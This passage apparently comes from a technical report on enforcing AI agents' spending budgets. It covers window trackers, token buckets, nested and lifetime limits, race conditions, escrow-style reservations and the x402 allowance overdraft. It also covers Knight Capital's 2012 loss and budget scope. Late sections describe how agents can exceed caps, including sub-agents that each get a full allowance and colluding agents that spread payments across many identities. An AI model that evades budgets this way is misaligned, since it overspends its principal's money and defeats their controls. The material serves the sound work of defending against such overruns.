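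Park and Sandhu proposed usage control, in which using a permission can change the facts that decide whether the next use is allowed. One of their examples is a customer who pays for digital content from prepaid credit:

- allow the use only if credit ≥ price;
- then set credit to credit − price.

The research agent's prepaid wallet follows the same rule. The second line matters as much as the first, because without it the credit would stay at $100 and the rule would only cap single payments.

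Park, Zhang and Sandhu (2004), in *Attribute Mutability in Usage Control*, distinguish facts that an administrator sets from facts that the system updates as people use it. A budget needs both a set limit and an updated total. For example, parents might let a child spend $20 a month at an online music store. Only the parents should change that limit, but the store's software updates the child's total after each purchase.

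They also show how to control a cost that builds up during use. With a prepaid phone card, the system divides the balance by the price per minute to find how long the call may last. It cuts the call off when the time runs out, then deducts the cost from the card. Software could limit a metered model call in a similar way by calculating a maximum number of tokens from the remaining budget.

A stored total can limit spending only if the rule reads it. Park and Sandhu give the example of a music library that lets any member play a track and adds the charge to the member's account afterwards. The library records how much each member owes, but its rule checks only membership, so a member can run up a bill of any size. A cloud account that charges by use has the same weakness unless something compares the bill with a limit before allowing the next call.

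## Spending limits over a period of time

The research agent can spend up to $100 each day, so the software that enforces its budget has to stop counting old payments at some point. A windowed tracker adds up spending over a period, such as an hour or a day, and compares the total with a limit. Engineers developed the common versions to control traffic on networks and websites, but most of the arithmetic works equally well for dollars.

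The four common designs differ mainly in how they stop counting old spending. This determines how much an agent can spend in a short time, even when the tracker works as designed. The table shows the most that each design permits under a $100 daily limit, if the agent's payments are small enough to use up every cent.

| Tracker | What the software stores | Most in a few minutes | Most in any 24 hours |
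|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | One total | $200 | $200 |
| Exact sliding window | The time and amount of every recent payment | $100 | $100 |
| Approximate sliding window | Two totals | About $100 | Nearly $200 |
| Token bucket | One balance and the time of its last update | About $100 | $200 |

### The fixed window

A fixed window divides time into separate periods, such as calendar days, and keeps one total. When the agent requests a payment, the software sets the total to zero if a new period has begun. If the total plus the new amount is within the limit, the software allows the payment and adds the amount to the total.

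Chainlink's *volume rate policy*, a rule for payments on a blockchain, limits the total each account can spend in a set period. The software divides the blockchain's clock time by the length of the period to get a period number, and resets each account's counter when that number changes. In Chainlink's example, an account with a limit of 10,000 units has already used 8,000, so the policy rejects a transaction of 3,000.

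The weakness of a daily limit is that the total resets to zero at midnight. Suppose the research agent makes ten $10 payments at 11:58 p.m., which uses up the day's $100, and ten more at 12:01 a.m. It has spent $200 in three minutes, although neither day's total exceeds $100.

Whether this is an aggregate violation depends on what the principal meant by "$100 a day". The agent has kept to the limit if it applies to each calendar day, but has spent twice the limit if it applies to any 24-hour period. People rarely specify which they mean, so a programmer who chooses a fixed window makes that choice for them.

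The window can start with the first request instead of at midnight. *Rate Limiting Strategies*, the guide to a software library named limits, describes this approach. The reset is then harder to predict from outside, but it still happens. An agent could spend one cent at noon on Monday to start the window, $99.99 just before noon on Tuesday, and another $100 just after noon.

### The exact sliding window

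An exact sliding window always covers the most recent 24 hours. The software keeps a list of payments with their times and amounts. When a request arrives, it deletes payments more than 24 hours old, adds up the rest, and allows the new payment if the total including it stays within $100.

Under this limit, an agent that spends $100 at 11:58 p.m. can't spend any more until 11:58 the next night, because its payments still count after midnight. It can't spend more than $100 in any 24-hour period, whenever the period starts.

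The agent can still spend the whole $100 at once. In *AESP*, Wang (2026) proposes a payment protocol for agents with rolling limits of this kind, and acknowledges that a burst could use up the remaining daily budget within seconds. In Wang's example, an attacker who knows the agent's permitted hours queues payments for the moment those hours begin. Spending stays within the limit, but the principal has no time to react before the day's money is gone.

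This tracker needs more memory than the running total in the previous section because payments leave the window at different times and must be listed separately. If the agent pays one cent at a time, the list can grow to 10,000 entries before the total reaches $100. In *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, Desgats describes the storage and processing as a serious drawback for Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a very large number of websites. But for one agent's payments, 10,000 entries is a small file, and a payment service normally keeps those records anyway.

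The limits guide describes a shortcut for counting requests. Under a limit of ten a minute, the software only has to look at the tenth most recent request. If that was more than a minute ago, it can allow another. The shortcut fails for money because payments differ in size, so the software has to add up the amounts.

### The approximate sliding window

Cloudflare's engineers wanted something close to a sliding window without the list. As Desgats explains, they kept two totals, one for the current fixed window and one for the previous window, and assumed that activity in the previous window had been even. The estimate is

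previous total × fraction of the current window still to come + current total.

Suppose the research agent spent $80 yesterday and has spent $30 so far today. It is 6 a.m., a quarter of the way through the day, so the last 24 hours include the final three-quarters of yesterday. The software estimates spending as

0.75 × $80 + $30 = $90.

If the agent now requests a $10 payment, the estimate rises to exactly $100 and the software allows it. But if the agent spent the whole $80 yesterday evening, all of it falls within the last 24 hours. In that case, the true total was already $110 before the payment and is $120 after it, so the software should have refused the payment.

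The software can also overcount. If the agent spent the $80 at 2 a.m. yesterday, none of it should still count. The true total is $30 and the agent should be able to spend another $70, but the software will allow only $10.

Desgats reports that the method worked well on Cloudflare's traffic. In an analysis of 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, it wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003% of requests. The estimated rate differed from the true one by 6% on average. Three sources got through despite exceeding their limit, all by less than 15%. I wouldn't expect these numbers to hold for agents' spending, because an agent may buy nothing for hours and then make all its purchases in one minute, a pattern the estimate handles badly.

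The most an agent can spend in 24 hours is nearly $200, as with a fixed window, but it can't spend the whole amount around midnight. If the agent spends $100 at 11:59 p.m., the software still counts all of it a minute later. The agent can spend up to $25 more by 6 a.m., $50 by noon and almost $100 by 11:58 that night. ClassDojo's *Even Better Rate Limiting* (2021) gives a similar example with a limit of 100 requests a minute. A user who makes all 100 at the end of one minute can make 25 more about 16 seconds later.

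ClassDojo suggests dividing the window into smaller parts, each with its own counter. For a daily budget, the software could keep 25 hourly totals and estimate only the oldest. Every payment from the past 23 hours would then count in full, so the agent could never spend more than $100 in any 23-hour period. It could still spend nearly $200 in just under 24 hours if it timed its payments precisely, but this is unlikely to happen by accident.

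### The token bucket

A token bucket can limit spending without a time window. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter on computer networks, describes an imaginary bucket that fills with tokens at a steady rate and loses any that overflow. The tokens were originally permissions to send data, but for spending limits they can be dollars.

Suppose the research agent's bucket holds at most $100 and refills at $100 a day, or about $4.17 an hour. The software deducts each payment it approves from the bucket and refuses any payment larger than what is left. When a request arrives, it calculates how much the bucket has refilled since the last update, so it doesn't need to add money continuously.

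If the agent buys nothing on Monday, it starts Tuesday with a full bucket. It can spend $100 just after midnight and another $100 during the day as the bucket refills, which makes $200 in 24 hours. After that it can average only $100 a day, because it has used up the initial $100.

The general formula is simple. Let the bucket hold at most B and refill at rate r. Over a time t, the agent can spend only what was in the bucket at the start and what flowed in afterwards, so

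spending ≤ B + rt.

If the bucket refills by B in each window of length W, then r = B/W. Over one full window the maximum is

B + (B/W) × W = 2B.

A principal who wants the agent to spend no more than $100 in any 24 hours can choose a smaller bucket and a slower refill, so that the bucket size and the daily refill add up to $100, such as a $40 bucket that refills at $60 a day. However, the agent could then buy only four $9 files at once instead of eleven, and averaged over a month it could spend only about $60 a day. Desgats says that Cloudflare decided against a closely related method partly because it is difficult to choose two suitable numbers.

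### Limits on requests and limits on money

Many services limit the number of requests instead of their cost. Under a limit of 60 requests a minute, an agent making $9 requests can spend $540 a minute, or $32,400 an hour. Any of the four trackers, even the exact sliding window, would permit this spending if it counted only requests.

A limit on requests restricts spending if every request also has a maximum price. With the research agent's $10 cap, a limit of 60 requests a minute keeps spending to at most $600 a minute. The ten-payment limit described earlier would keep the agent within $100 a day, but would also stop it from making a hundred one-cent purchases.

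Still, slower spending gives people more time to notice a problem. At the average price of the accounting agent's calls, a limit of 60 calls a minute would have kept an hour's bill to about $12,000 instead of $50,000.

Cloudflare's *Spend limits* distinguishes limits on the number of requests from limits on their cost in dollars. The company's AI Gateway, a service that passes requests to language models, has a setting for each. An owner may want both, since 10,000 one-cent requests fit within a $100 budget but might overload a small server.

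### Slow spending and nested windows

Even a perfect daily tracker can't enforce a monthly budget. If the research agent spends $100 a day, it reaches its $1,000 monthly limit on day ten and has spent $3,000 by the end of a 30-day month.

The principal could lower the daily limit to $33, which would keep spending under $1,000 in a 30-day month. But then the agent could buy only three $9 files a day, even if it had bought nothing for the past two weeks. Research agents often need many files at the start of a task and few afterwards, so this would be a bad limit for them.

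Nested windows solve this problem by applying several limits at once. The software keeps one total for the day and another for the month, and allows a payment only if both totals stay within their limits. With limits of $100 a day and $1,000 a month, the agent can spend $100 on each of the first ten days, but nothing more until the next month.

Shorter windows also make resets less harmful. If the principal adds a fixed limit of $25 an hour to the fixed limit of $100 a day, the agent can spend only $50 within a few minutes around midnight, instead of $200. It can still spend $200 across the two days, but this takes about six hours. The limits guide recommends this combination for requests, and *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes a similar arrangement, with a small bucket for bursts and a larger one for the long-term average.

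Several payment systems for agents already use nested limits. Wang combines a rolling 24-hour limit, a rolling seven-day limit and a limit for each calendar month. Circle, which issues USDC, has a similar design for agents' wallets. Under its *custom policies*, anyone who sets a limit must specify a maximum per transaction, day, week and month, each no larger than the next. A daily limit above the weekly one would never take effect, because the agent would reach the weekly limit first. If nobody sets a limit, a default of 100 USDC a month applies.

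Circle gives an example with limits of $100 per transaction, $500 a day, $2,000 a week and $5,000 a month. An agent that spent as fast as possible would reach the weekly limit on its fourth day. If the week and month began together, it would reach the monthly limit on day 16. Each limit therefore blocks spending that the limits over shorter periods would allow. A monthly limit of $16,000 would have no effect, since even an agent that spent $500 on all 31 days would spend only $15,500.

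### What a lifetime limit adds

Nested windows still allow unlimited spending if the agent runs for long enough. A monthly limit of $1,000 permits $12,000 a year, and an agent that nobody remembers to switch off can keep spending after its project has ended.

A lifetime limit is a total that never resets, so the agent can't spend twice the limit by spending just before and just after a reset. If the research project has a lifetime limit of $2,500, the agent can spend $1,000 in each of the first two months and $500 in the third. It then has to stop, even if some of that month's allowance remains.

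A wallet that nobody refills also sets a lifetime limit. Fireblocks, a company that stores digital currencies for businesses, describes an agent's wallet balance as a hard ceiling on its spending and advises companies to keep it small. It also recommends topping up the wallet on a schedule, which turns the lifetime limit into a periodic one.

An expiry date also caps the total, though more loosely. Six calendar months at $1,000 a month can't cost more than $6,000. But the agent can still spend the full allowance every month, even if the work needs only $2,500 in total.

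The disadvantage of a lifetime limit is that the agent may run out of money halfway through a useful task, and somebody must then decide whether to raise the limit. I think that interruption is worthwhile for a project with a definite end, because it forces the principal to look at the total at least once.

### Three documented designs

Cloudflare's limits apply to calls to language models, while Fireblocks' period limits, described in its *Policy rule parameters*, apply to transfers of digital currency. The United Kingdom has a comparable system for bank accounts called variable recurring payments. A customer approves a set of limits once, and a payment company can then take varying amounts without asking again. Open Banking's *VRP Payments with SCA exemption* (2026), the current standard for these payments, requires a maximum for each payment and at least one maximum for a period.

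| Design | Available periods | At the limit | Limit on lifetime spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Rolling or fixed windows | Blocks calls until the window resets, or switches to a cheaper model | None documented |
| Fireblocks | Up to 360 hours | Refuses transfers or requires more approvals | The wallet's balance |
| Open Banking | Day, week, fortnight, month, half-year or year | The bank rejects the payment | None; an expiry date is optional |

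The UK system makes nesting easy. According to Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs*, one consent can contain up to six periodic limits, and banks may not reduce that number. If each bank could set its own maximum number, payment companies would have to design their services for the bank that supported the fewest limits.

All of these limits use fixed windows, which start either on calendar dates or on the date of the consent. One example in the Open Banking guidance allows up to £100 per payment and £1,000 per calendar month. A payment company could therefore take £1,000 on the evening of 31 July and another £1,000 just after midnight. A daily limit of £200 in the same consent would reduce the combined £2,000 to £400.

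Open Banking's *Domestic VRP consents* prevents a similar problem in the first calendar period by reducing that period's limit in proportion to the days left. A consent for £300 a month that begins on 6 June permits £250 that month, because 25 of June's 30 days remain. If it began on 30 June, it would permit only £10 that day instead of the full £300.

Under the Open Banking rules, a refund doesn't restore any of the allowance, which is the strict approach described earlier. But if a customer leaves the expiry date blank, the consent stays valid indefinitely, even if nobody uses it for more than 13 months. The standard has no field for a maximum total over the life of the consent, so a forgotten consent with a £1,000 monthly limit permits up to £12,000 a year.

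Fireblocks allows a maximum period of 360 hours, or 15 days, so a company can't directly set a monthly limit. It could allow $500 every 15 days instead of $1,000 a month, but this would block $600 of spending in a busy week, which the monthly budget permits.

The order of the rules also matters because Fireblocks' engine, like the Coinbase engine described earlier, applies the first rule that matches. Fireblocks' *Policies are an important security tool* warns customers to put rules about totals above rules about single transactions. Suppose a company's first rule allows any payment of up to $10, and its second blocks payments once the day's total exceeds $100. The engine would allow the research agent's payments for all twelve files under the first rule. It would add each payment to the day's total but never check that total against the $100 limit.

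A more serious doubt is whether these limits cover agents' x402 payments. Fireblocks' *x402 Agent* recommends an hourly or daily limit, but each payment authorisation is a structured message, known as typed data. Fireblocks' rule guide offers period limits only for transfers. Another Fireblocks list includes a few more types of operation but explicitly excludes typed messages. The company may treat x402 payments as transfers, but its documentation doesn't make that clear. Anyone who relies on the limit should first test it with small payments.

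Cloudflare lets an owner set up to 20 spending rules on each gateway, and a call must satisfy every rule that applies to it. If the owner uses the option to switch to a cheaper model but the budget covers only the expensive one, the agent can keep spending on the cheaper model, so the owner needs another rule for the combined total.

Cloudflare estimates each call's cost from the number of tokens and the model's price, and adds it to the total only after the call finishes. A single long answer can therefore take the agent over its budget, like the $8 model call described earlier. Several simultaneous calls can exceed the limit by more, because the gateway may allow all of them before recording the cost of any.

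## Keeping a running total that cannot be overspent

A running total can fail when two requests arrive together. Suppose the research agent has bought ten files today and spent $90 of its $100. Its software then requests the eleventh and twelfth files at the same moment, and the policy engine handles the two requests side by side:

1. For the eleventh file, the engine reads a total of $90.
2. For the twelfth file, it also reads $90, because it hasn't recorded the eleventh yet.
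3. It adds $9 to $90 for each request, gets $99 both times, and allows both.
4. The agent pays for both files, and the day's spending reaches $108.

This is a race condition. The engine has a rule about the total and calculates correctly, but the total it read for one payment is out of date once the other goes through. If the twelfth request had arrived a second later, the engine would have read $99 and refused the request.

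The overshoot grows with the number of simultaneous requests. The remaining $10 is enough for any one file. If the agent requests fifty files at once and the engine reads a running total of $90 each time, all fifty requests pass and the day's spending reaches $540.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced this kind of race with several agents drawing on one budget. With an unprotected counter, spending went over the limit in all 30 runs. Three versions written to prevent the race, including one that locked the counter, never went over in 30 runs each. Khan built the test to trigger the race, so the results don't show how often it happens in practice. The same pattern accounts for 11 of the 110 entries in the paper's catalogue of budget problems in agent software, by Khan's classification, although a second rater often sorted the entries differently.

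### Checking and reserving in one step

To prevent the race, the engine has to read the total, compare it with the limit and write the new total in one step that no other request can interrupt. Programmers call such a step atomic. The engine can lock the total while it works, or give the database a single instruction such as "add $9 to the total if the total is $91 or less".

If the eleventh request goes first, the total rises from $90 to $99. The engine then handles the twelfth, finds that $99 is more than $91, and refuses it. If the twelfth goes first, the engine refuses the eleventh instead. Either way the agent gets one file and stays within its budget.

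The engine can do all this in a fraction of a second, but the payment may take much longer. If the engine kept the total locked until the money moved, the agent could make only one payment at a time. The engine therefore sets the $9 aside as a reservation before the payment starts, then unlocks the total immediately.

### O'Neil's escrow method

Reservations of this kind come from database research. In 1986, O'Neil's *The Escrow Transactional Method* described how many users could draw on one quantity, such as a warehouse's stock of a product, without waiting for each other. Databases usually locked a record until the user changing it had finished, so a clerk who checked the stock and then discussed the price with a customer would have blocked every other sale of that product.

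An earlier IBM system avoided the long lock by checking the stock at the time of the request and again at the end of the transaction. But the second check could fail after the clerk had promised the goods. O'Neil wanted a request to stay valid once it had passed, so his method sets the requested quantity aside and tracks the lowest and highest levels the stock could end up at.

In his example, a warehouse holds 100 units. One order reserves 50, so the final stock could be anything from 50 to 100, depending on whether the order goes through. A second order is for another 50, on condition that at least 20 remain. The system refuses it because the stock could fall to zero. The second order then reserves only 20, which lowers the minimum to 30. The system checks every order that removes units against the lowest possible stock.

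The agent's budget works the same way. The minimum is the money that will be left if every outstanding payment succeeds, and the engine should compare each new request with that figure.

A request that the engine refuses now may fit a minute later. If the engine has reserved $9 for the eleventh file, the twelfth doesn't fit, but it will if the eleventh payment fails. O'Neil decided that it was usually better to refuse such requests at once and tell the user that the quantity might become free, rather than make them wait, because requests that wait for each other can get stuck permanently. An agent's payment software could likewise return either "over budget" or "try again when outstanding payments finish".

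### The life of a reservation

A reservation starts when the engine sets the money aside. It normally ends when the engine confirms it, which records the amount as spent, or cancels it, which returns the money to the budget. If neither happens by a deadline, the reservation can expire. The table is based on the eleventh and twelfth files.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either request | $90 | $0 | $10 |
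| Engine reserves $9 for the eleventh file | $90 | $9 | $1 |
| Engine refuses the twelfth file | $90 | $9 | $1 |
| If the eleventh payment succeeds | $99 | $0 | $1 |
| If the eleventh payment fails | $90 | $0 | $10 |

A short proof shows why this keeps the agent within its budget. Let S be the amount spent, R the amount reserved and B the budget. When the agent requests a payment of at most a, the engine allows it only if

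S + R + a ≤ B

and then adds a to R in the same indivisible step. S + R is therefore still no more than B. When a payment succeeds at an actual cost of c, the engine subtracts a from R and adds c to S, so S + R changes by c − a. This is zero or less as long as c is no more than a. Cancelling a reservation only reduces R. S + R can therefore never exceed B, and neither can S.

The proof assumes that the agent can't pay without a reservation, that no payment costs more than its reservation, and that the engine cancels a reservation only when the payment can no longer happen. It also assumes that amounts are never negative. *Concordat* (2026), which describes software for coordinating agents, reports that an early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent's allowance could grow when it handed part of the budget to another agent. The next version fixed this.

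With a daily limit, the engine should reset only S to zero at midnight and keep each reservation in R until the payment's outcome is confirmed. If it also reset R, the running total would omit payments that are still in progress.

### Payments with an unknown outcome

Suppose the engine reserves $9, the wallet signs the payment, the agent sends it to the seller, and the connection drops before an answer arrives. The seller may never have received the payment, or it may have collected the money. If the engine cancels the reservation and the seller did collect, the agent can spend the same $9 twice. If the engine keeps the reservation and the seller didn't collect, the agent loses $9 of its budget without having spent it.

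A payment reported as failed may still go through. Ling and colleagues explain that an x402 facilitator can stop waiting and report a failure while the blockchain is still processing the payment.

In a single step, the budget tracker in Wang's AESP protocol checks the daily, weekly and monthly totals, including outstanding reservations, and reserves the new amount in all three. It does the same for payments a person has approved. The reservation becomes spending as soon as the software returns a signature. It may be released only if signing does not complete, because once the software has returned a signed transaction, the agent could still send it to the blockchain.

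*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a similar approach to metered resources such as model calls. The software releases a reservation if the operation certainly never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement is available, it charges the full reserved amount.

Both rules protect the budget, but they also block some useful purchases. If the agent has spent $90 and a $9 payment leaves the wallet but never reaches the seller, the agent can't buy another file that day. O'Neil accepted a similar tradeoff. He compared his method to an escrow officer who sets aside the money for one uncertain deal so the company can carry on with its other business. The officer returns the money only when it is clear that nobody acting in good faith could have completed the deal.

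A reservation needs a deadline, because otherwise a crash between reserving and paying would tie up the money permanently. But if the reservation expires before the signed payment does, the total can still exceed the budget. Suppose a reservation lasts ten minutes and the signed payment is valid for an hour. After ten minutes the engine frees the $9 and the agent spends it on another file, which brings the total to $99. Half an hour later the first seller collects its $9, and the total is $108 again.

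The signed payment should therefore expire before the reservation does. An x402 authorisation has an expiry time, which allows a less strict rule than Wang's. Once that time has passed, the engine could check the blockchain and release the reserved money if the seller never collected it.

The engine's reservations also have to survive a crash. O'Neil's method can write a reservation to disk before reporting success to the user, so a restart doesn't erase it. *Agent libOS* keeps unresolved reservations for the recovery process, because a bookkeeping failure can't undo a payment already made.

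### Retries and refunds

When a payment request gets no answer, software commonly sends it again. The engine then has to determine whether the repeated request is a retry or a new purchase. If it gets this wrong, it may reserve $18 for a $9 file, or the agent may pay twice.

The usual solution is an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent's software attaches to a payment and repeats on every retry. The prototype by Uddin and colleagues uses one. If the payment service has already processed a request's key, it returns the original token and doesn't take a second payment. If the software retries a completed payment under a new key, the service rejects it because the seller's reference number is the same. But if the software starts again by asking the seller for a new price and reference number, the service treats this as a new purchase.

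Refunds raise the opposite problem, because a promised refund may never arrive. In O'Neil's warehouse example, a return of 30 units raises the highest possible stock from 100 to 130 but leaves the lowest at 30 until the return is final. Similarly, a seller's promise to refund $9 shouldn't let the agent spend another $9.

Even a completed refund can let the agent overspend if the software subtracts it from the wrong day's total. Suppose the agent returns $50 worth of yesterday's files this morning, before it has bought anything. If the software subtracts $50 from today's total, the total becomes −$50 and the agent can spend $150 today. To avoid this, the software can credit the refund to the day of the purchase, or follow the Open Banking rule and not restore the allowance.

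### Model calls priced afterwards

A metered model call often has a maximum price, because the software knows roughly how much text it is sending and can limit the length of the answer. The software can therefore reserve the maximum cost before the call and release the unspent part afterwards.

For example, suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens it reads and $25 per million it writes. The agent sends 100,000 tokens and limits the answer to 20,000. The most the call can cost is

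100,000 × $0.000005 + 20,000 × $0.000025 = $0.50 + $0.50 = $1.00.

The engine reserves $1.00. The answer is 4,000 tokens long, so the call costs $0.60 and the engine releases $0.40. If only $0.80 remained in the budget before the call, the engine could refuse it or allow it with a shorter limit of 12,000 tokens. *Concordat*'s software similarly limits each answer to the number of tokens left in the agent's budget, but it doesn't include the models' prices, so the application has to supply any dollar amounts.

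Reserving the maximum would have prevented the $8 model call described earlier. The engine would have reserved at least $8 instead of the estimated $4, and refused the call because only $5 remained.

However, maximums can be much higher than actual costs. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, although the median was 2.5 times. At six times the cost, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day at $0.50 each would reserve $3,000 for $500 of use. Counting the input tokens exactly before each call reduced the reservation to about the actual cost, but added roughly one to two seconds per call.

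Large reservations also make an agent stop early. In one of Khan's tests, with a budget of about half a cent, his software blocked the first call in all 30 runs, so the agent did no work. The system he compared it with overspent in all 30.

Khan's guarantee assumes that the software never underestimates the input, that the provider enforces the limit on the answer, that prices stay the same during the session, and that the provider reports usage accurately. He warns that the second assumption fails for reasoning models, which generate hidden tokens before they answer. Providers bill for these tokens, he says, but the limit on the answer doesn't cover them. For these models, he recommends using the provider's own controls on reasoning as the main limit.

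Software that adds up costs only after each call can't avoid overspending in this way. In Khan's comparison, two systems that checked the cost afterwards each allowed one call too many and then stopped. Systems that limited the number of calls or turns did much worse, and in one case spending exceeded the budget by up to 1,395%. This figure is so high partly because the budget was again about half a cent, so a single call could use up a large share of it. With a $100 budget, one extra call of that size would hardly matter.

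### The allowance overdraft in x402

Sellers can also lose money if they check a balance without reserving it. Under x402's "upto" scheme, the seller does the work and then deducts the actual cost from the buyer's allowance. Ling and colleagues found what they call an "allowance overdraft", in which the seller's software checks that the buyer's remaining allowance is above a small minimum but doesn't reserve any of it. Several requests can therefore pass against the same allowance and together cost far more than it covers.

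In the race between the research agent's files, the principal bears the loss, but here the seller does. The blockchain still rejects any deduction that exceeds the allowance, so the buyer's limit holds, but the seller has already delivered the work. In Ling and colleagues' test on a live service, the seller collected only a small fraction of the cost.

They reported the flaw to the companies involved. It affects few sellers so far, because fewer than 1% of the x402 services they examined used the upto scheme. They classify it as a flaw in the protocol's design, which means that a seller can follow the specification and still have the problem.

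### What the APEX test shows

Uddin and colleagues tested the budget check in their prototype, APEX, which has the same $10 per-payment and $100 daily limits as the research agent. They also state a guarantee that the payments it accepts will never total more than the budget, assuming that the software checks each payment before settling it and that no payment has a negative cost.

If requests can arrive together, the guarantee holds only if the check and the reservation are also one step. In the race at the start of this section, the engine checks both payments before either settles, and both amounts are positive, yet the total reaches $108. APEX records payments in database transactions that block other changes, which would prevent the race if the budget check were inside the transaction. The published sequence lists the check as a separate, earlier step, and none of the test scenarios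 includes simultaneous requests.

The researchers ran six scenarios with the budget rules on and off. Each payment was $10.

| Scenario | Requests per run | Spending without rules | Spending with rules | Success rate with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 20 | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| Overspending | 15 | $150 | $100 | 66.7% |
| Reused payment tokens | 10 | $100 | $100 | 0% |
| Invalid payment tokens | 10 | $0 | $0 | 0% |
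| Tokens close to expiry | 5 | $50 | $50 | 100% |
| Retried payments | 5 | $50 | $50 | 100% |
| All scenarios | 65 | $550 | $400 | 52.8% |

The rules reduced total spending by $150, or 27.3%. All of the reduction came from the first two scenarios, and its size depends on how large those scenarios were. In one of them, twenty $10 payments would have cost $200, so the $100 budget stopped ten. With 100 payments, the rules would have prevented $900 of spending. The 27.3% therefore isn't an estimate of what a company would save.

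The 52.8% success rate is the unweighted average of the six rates in the table, although Uddin and colleagues describe it as the rate for legitimate requests. Two of the six scenarios are attacks, in which the correct success rate is zero. In the other four, 30 of 45 requests succeeded (66.7%), and the budget blocked the remaining 15, as the rules required.

The test shows that the code can stop at exactly $100, which is worth checking because a programming error could easily make a budget rule count the wrong payments or stop one payment late. But the researchers chose the scenarios and ran everything on one machine with simulated payments. They acknowledge that this setup doesn't reflect competition between requests in a larger system. The test also can't show how often a budget would interrupt useful work, because nobody was using the agent for real tasks.

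### Caps and alerts

A cap refuses the next payment when the budget runs out. An alert sends someone a message, and the agent can keep spending until that person stops it. If the agent spends at a steady rate, the extra cost is

overshoot = rate of spending × delay.

An agent spending $50,000 an hour, roughly the rate of the accounting agent in the Mandiant report, spends about $8,300 during a ten-minute delay. In that time, the provider has to update the bill, and someone has to read the message and cut off the agent's access. At night or on a weekend, this would usually take longer than ten minutes.

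The principal can set the alert below the real limit to leave time to respond. With a $10,000 limit and the same rate and delay, the alert would have to go out at about $1,700. But the principal has to predict the rate, and alerts matter most when an agent is spending much faster than anyone expected. The approach cannot work for a $100 budget, because an agent spending $50,000 an hour uses it up in about seven seconds.

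Alerts are still useful alongside a cap. They can notify the principal when the agent has stopped because it ran out of money, or when it is spending unusually fast but is still within its budget.

Khan found no case in his catalogue in which anything stopped an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is weak evidence about how well caps work, because he collected cases by searching for reports of overruns, and people rarely file a bug report when a cap works.

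A cap restrains an agent only if the agent can't change it, so Wang requires the limits and running totals to be kept in storage that the agent can't write to.

### Knight Capital and Rule 15c3-5

Long before AI agents could pay for things, stock trading had an example of a limit that did not act as a cap. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to the stock market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the causes in an order against the firm in October 2013.

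Knight had installed new software on seven of eight servers and left old code on the last one. The old code split customers' orders into smaller ones. It had once kept a running total of the shares bought or sold, and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight moved that counting function in 2005 and didn't retest the old code. When new orders activated the code by mistake in 2012, it kept sending small orders after it had filled the original ones.

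While processing 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The trades covered about 397 million shares, or roughly 100 shares each, which is an ordinary size. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

Knight's unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million position limit, but the firm hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, and it relied on a person to notice a problem. The tool didn't show the account's limit, so that person also had to know it. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

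The SEC already had a rule against this, Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in 2010 for brokers with direct access to a stock market. Before an order reaches the market, the broker's controls must reject it if its price or size is unreasonable, or if it would take the total past a preset credit or capital threshold. In the first case it brought under the rule, the SEC found that Knight had violated these requirements and fined the firm $12 million.

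## Whose spending is added together

Even an accurate running total can fail to enforce a budget if it leaves out some of the spending. Suppose the research agent's principal gives it $50 for a task, and the agent creates ten sub-agents to search different sources. The software gives each sub-agent a $50 limit, copied from the task's budget, and keeps a separate total for each. It reserves money before every payment, so no sub-agent goes over $50, but together they can spend $500.

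The error is in the budget scope, the set of agents, accounts and tasks whose spending the software adds into one total. The principal meant $50 for the whole task, but the software applied that limit to each sub-agent. If the software keeps k separate totals, each with a limit of L, the agents can spend up to kL even if every total is accurate.

### Totals that leave something out

An agent working alone can have the same problem if it has more than one way to pay. If the research agent has a card and a stablecoin wallet, each with a daily limit of $100, it can spend $200 a day. The card issuer has no record of the wallet's payments and the wallet's policy engine has no record of the card's, so neither can enforce a combined limit.

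Limits for each provider add up in the same way. Stripe Projects, which lets agents set up services from several technology companies, launched on 30 April 2026 with a default limit of $100 a month per provider, according to a summary on sysdesign-wiki. The summary puts the worst-case monthly total at the limit times the number of providers. An agent that uses eight providers could therefore spend $800 a month, or $900 if it signs up with a ninth.

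Wang's AESP protocol keeps a separate total for each digital currency on each blockchain and doesn't convert between them. An agent that may spend 100 USDC a day on one blockchain and 100 USDC a day on another can therefore spend 200 USDC a day in total. Wang acknowledges that these limits don't form a combined cap. But the protocol doesn't automatically approve payments in a currency for which the principal set no limit, so an agent can't escape its budget by switching to such a currency.

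Changing a spending limit can also reset the total. Dakota, which provides stablecoin payment software, records each agent's spending under a permission it calls a mandate. Customers once had to cancel a mandate and create another to change its limit, and the new one started from zero. According to Dakota's documentation, this "silently gave the agent a fresh budget". Customers can now amend a mandate and keep its total. If an agent has spent 9,000 of a 10,000 monthly limit and the customer raises the limit to 20,000, the agent has 11,000 left instead of 20,000. Canceling and replacing a mandate would presumably still reset the total.

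### Agents with several identities

Before the software can add a payment to a total, it has to determine whose payment it is. Zhang and colleagues point out that a valid key alone doesn't establish this, because the same agent may have used a different key a minute ago. They warn that colluding agents could spread their payments across many identities, each staying within its own limits.

The ten sub-agents did this without colluding. New identities also take almost no effort to make. In the Agent Identity Protocol, a research design for signed permissions, an agent can create a sub-agent's identity by generating a pair of cryptographic keys. If the software kept a separate total for each identity, every new sub-agent would get a new allowance.

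Blockchain addresses are an even worse basis for a total. Wang's protocol uses a new address for each transaction, so that outsiders can't easily link an agent's payments. Software that added up spending by address would count each of the twelve $9 file purchases as a different customer's first. The software that signs the payments has to keep the total, because it can link each request to the agent that made it.

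It is safer to attach the total to something the agent can't create more of, such as the principal's account or a task that only the principal can open. Then, however many sub-agents the agent creates, their payments all count toward the same total.

### A ceiling without a balance

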